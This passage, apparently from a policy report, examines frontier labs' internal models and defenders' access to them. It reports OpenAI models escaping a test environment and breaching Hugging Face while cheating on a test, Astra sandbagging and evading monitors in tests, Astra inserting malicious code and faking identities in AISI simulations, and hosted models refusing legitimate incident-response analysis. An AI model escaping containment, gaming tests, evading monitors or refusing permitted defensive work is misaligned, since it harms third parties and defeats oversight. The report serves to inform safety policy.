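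The labs' own policies only partly fill this gap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, requires the company to discuss risks publicly when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Its risk reports also cover models that only its staff use, but only if Anthropic determines that they could add significant risk. A lab can also change its policy. In February Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

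### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that one was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to the unreleased model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1.

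The models obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI trains several research models that it does not plan to release, including Internal Model 1 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models getting around restrictions on their environment |
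| 11 July | Models are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alarm |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had warning signs more than six weeks before the breach, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how serious those signs were, and outsiders knew even less. The executive order's 30 days would not have helped, because OpenAI did not plan to release this model.

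The incident shows that an internal model can do harm before outsiders can prepare. The incident is weaker evidence that the model succeeded because it was far more skilled than anything outside the lab, since Internal Model 1 was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

Missing safeguards also contributed. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer protections than its customers get, to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that ChatGPT's standard setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but didn't use it on these tests. It believes the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A lab may therefore be running a model in its most dangerous form before any outsider gets the safer version.

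Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had said within a month that their models had hacked into real organisations during pre-release tests. UK AISI was adding network controls and live monitoring to its own tests. Earlier access for outside testers would give more people a chance to notice a dangerous model, but each test site would be another place the model could escape from.

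OpenAI responded by quarantining Internal Model 1's weights, delaying its main training runs and extending its monitoring. For Astra, it also added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. These measures make internal models safer but don't let outsiders see them earlier. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August, about six weeks after the breach.

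### What could the responders use?

Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme only after the incident. Its responders used AI agents to reconstruct the attacker's actions from about 17,600 logged events. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, but Commey recounts that those models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands and malicious code.

The responders then finished the analysis on their own hardware with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released only a month before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Running the model locally also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside Hugging Face. Using OpenAI's service would have meant sending this evidence to the company whose models had broken in.

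The case shows that a defender can lose the use of hosted models during an emergency even if the provider has not withdrawn access. It doesn't establish how often commercial models obstruct this kind of work, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result, because Hugging Face did not name the services that refused and, as Commey points out, nobody has compared the models on the same evidence.

Vetting could have prevented some of the refusals. In tests OpenAI published with Astra, the model completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. It also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws with Daybreak Blue. These tests don't measure help during a live break-in, and a team would have to join before the break-in happened.

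Commey suggests two ways for operators of critical infrastructure to prepare. They could keep on their own machines a model they have already checked, or the provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode with case-by-case approval, isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Hugging Face recommended that labs keep safeguards on hosted models and that defenders have a self-hosted fallback.

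A fallback will usually be weaker than the lab's best model, as GLM-5.2 was. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to reconstruct this attack, though reconstructing it may have been easier than carrying it out.

### What do vetted users never receive?

Even the most trusted members of Daybreak and Project Glasswing borrow a model that the lab runs. The lab keeps several advantages.

- **The weights.** Members can't keep a copy of the model or run it after the lab cuts them off. OpenAI encrypts its saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them inside the company too.

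- **The computing power.** OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in Astra gives an idea of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that one part of the automated search used 200,000 hours of chip time, which is about 23 years on a single chip. The figure leaves out the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks.

- **The newest training runs.** While OpenAI was training Internal Model 1 in May and June, its most trusted outside defenders had GPT-5.5-Cyber.

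- **Control over the model.** The lab sets the safeguards, monitors the work and decides when to change the model. Daybreak Blue members can do most defensive work with Astra, but it fully completes only 3.5% of requests on OpenAI's test of advanced cyber tasks.

OpenAI's own testers can also read Astra's full reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, neither of which outside users can see. OpenAI considers this access a significant advantage in finding weaknesses.

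Selected outside testers get more access than defenders do. Four private companies that tried to break Astra's safeguards could see which layer had blocked each request. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version without the usual refusals. But the lab still chose which versions the testers could use.

The US government has tried to limit this kind of dependence for its own national security work. Commey reports that the June memorandum tells agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing systems the agencies rely on, and lets agencies adapt open-source models where ordinary commercial access is unsuitable. A hospital or small software company has much less power to demand such terms.

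### What if the threat is the lender?

Early access to a lab's model can protect a hospital from a ransomware gang because the lab and the hospital both want the gang to fail. It offers much weaker protection if the danger comes from the lab.

People who control the lab could read defenders' work, weaken the model defenders use or cut off their access, while keeping a stronger model for themselves. There is no public evidence that a lab has used early access in this way. An intruder who took over the lab's systems could do the same to every customer at once. Commey lists this kind of shared compromise among the risks of hosted models, along with surveillance and unfair refusals, though the mathematical model doesn't estimate them separately.

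The danger could also come from the model itself. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview considered whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models. A defender who asks the same model to look for signs of tampering is relying on it to expose its own behaviour.

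OpenAI's tests show why that may not work. When testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do this, not that it tends to. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

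An honest mistake can be just as hard to catch if every copy of a model makes it. Suppose the appointment-book company has two AI systems check a patch, and each misses 10% of dangerous errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both. But if both are copies of one model, they could miss the same 10%, and the second check would add nothing. Thousands of companies using that model would then have the same weakness, and an attacker who discovered it could use it against all of them.

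### What outsiders gain anyway

Early access still gives outsiders some protection against a lab's lead, partly by warning them of what is coming. Axios reported that the White House was able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities before its limited release in June. Even people who can't use a model can learn from those who have examined it. Anthropic said it would let some external reviewers read the redacted parts of its Mythos Preview risk report and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

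Outside testers can also reach a different conclusion from the lab. OpenAI had presented Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it put malicious code into open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results may exaggerate what it would do in reality. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, said Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real.

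This kind of testing narrows the knowledge gap, but only for models that the lab agrees to share. It also doesn't guarantee a timely warning. UK AISI published these findings more than three weeks after Astra's release began.

Repairing software also helps against models that outsiders never see, because nobody can exploit a flaw once it is fixed. Labs can help by using their internal models to find flaws and reporting them. In pre-release tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the maintainers. Users of that software can benefit from the lab's lead without access to the model.

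It is less certain how well hardened software resists the strongest models. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own experts had more success with Astra, which they let run on its own with up to 64 helper agents. It wrote a working attack on a hardened browser in 29 hours, though that copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

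Hardening therefore makes attacks slower and more expensive, but a lab with enough computing power may still succeed. It also addresses only the part of the lab's lead that depends on exploiting software flaws. Patching a browser doesn't reduce a lab's advantage in research or stop a model from tampering with its developer's safety tests.

Access to several labs' models gives some protection against a fault in one of them. A defender could have an Anthropic model check a patch that an OpenAI model wrote, and neither company could quietly weaken both models. The two models might still make some of the same mistakes, since both labs have had models break into real organisations during tests. An older open-weight model, which no lab can switch off, could also check the patch.

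These comparisons cover only the models outsiders can use. A lab's rivals are the most likely to have a model comparable to its best internal one, but they may be no more willing to share theirs.
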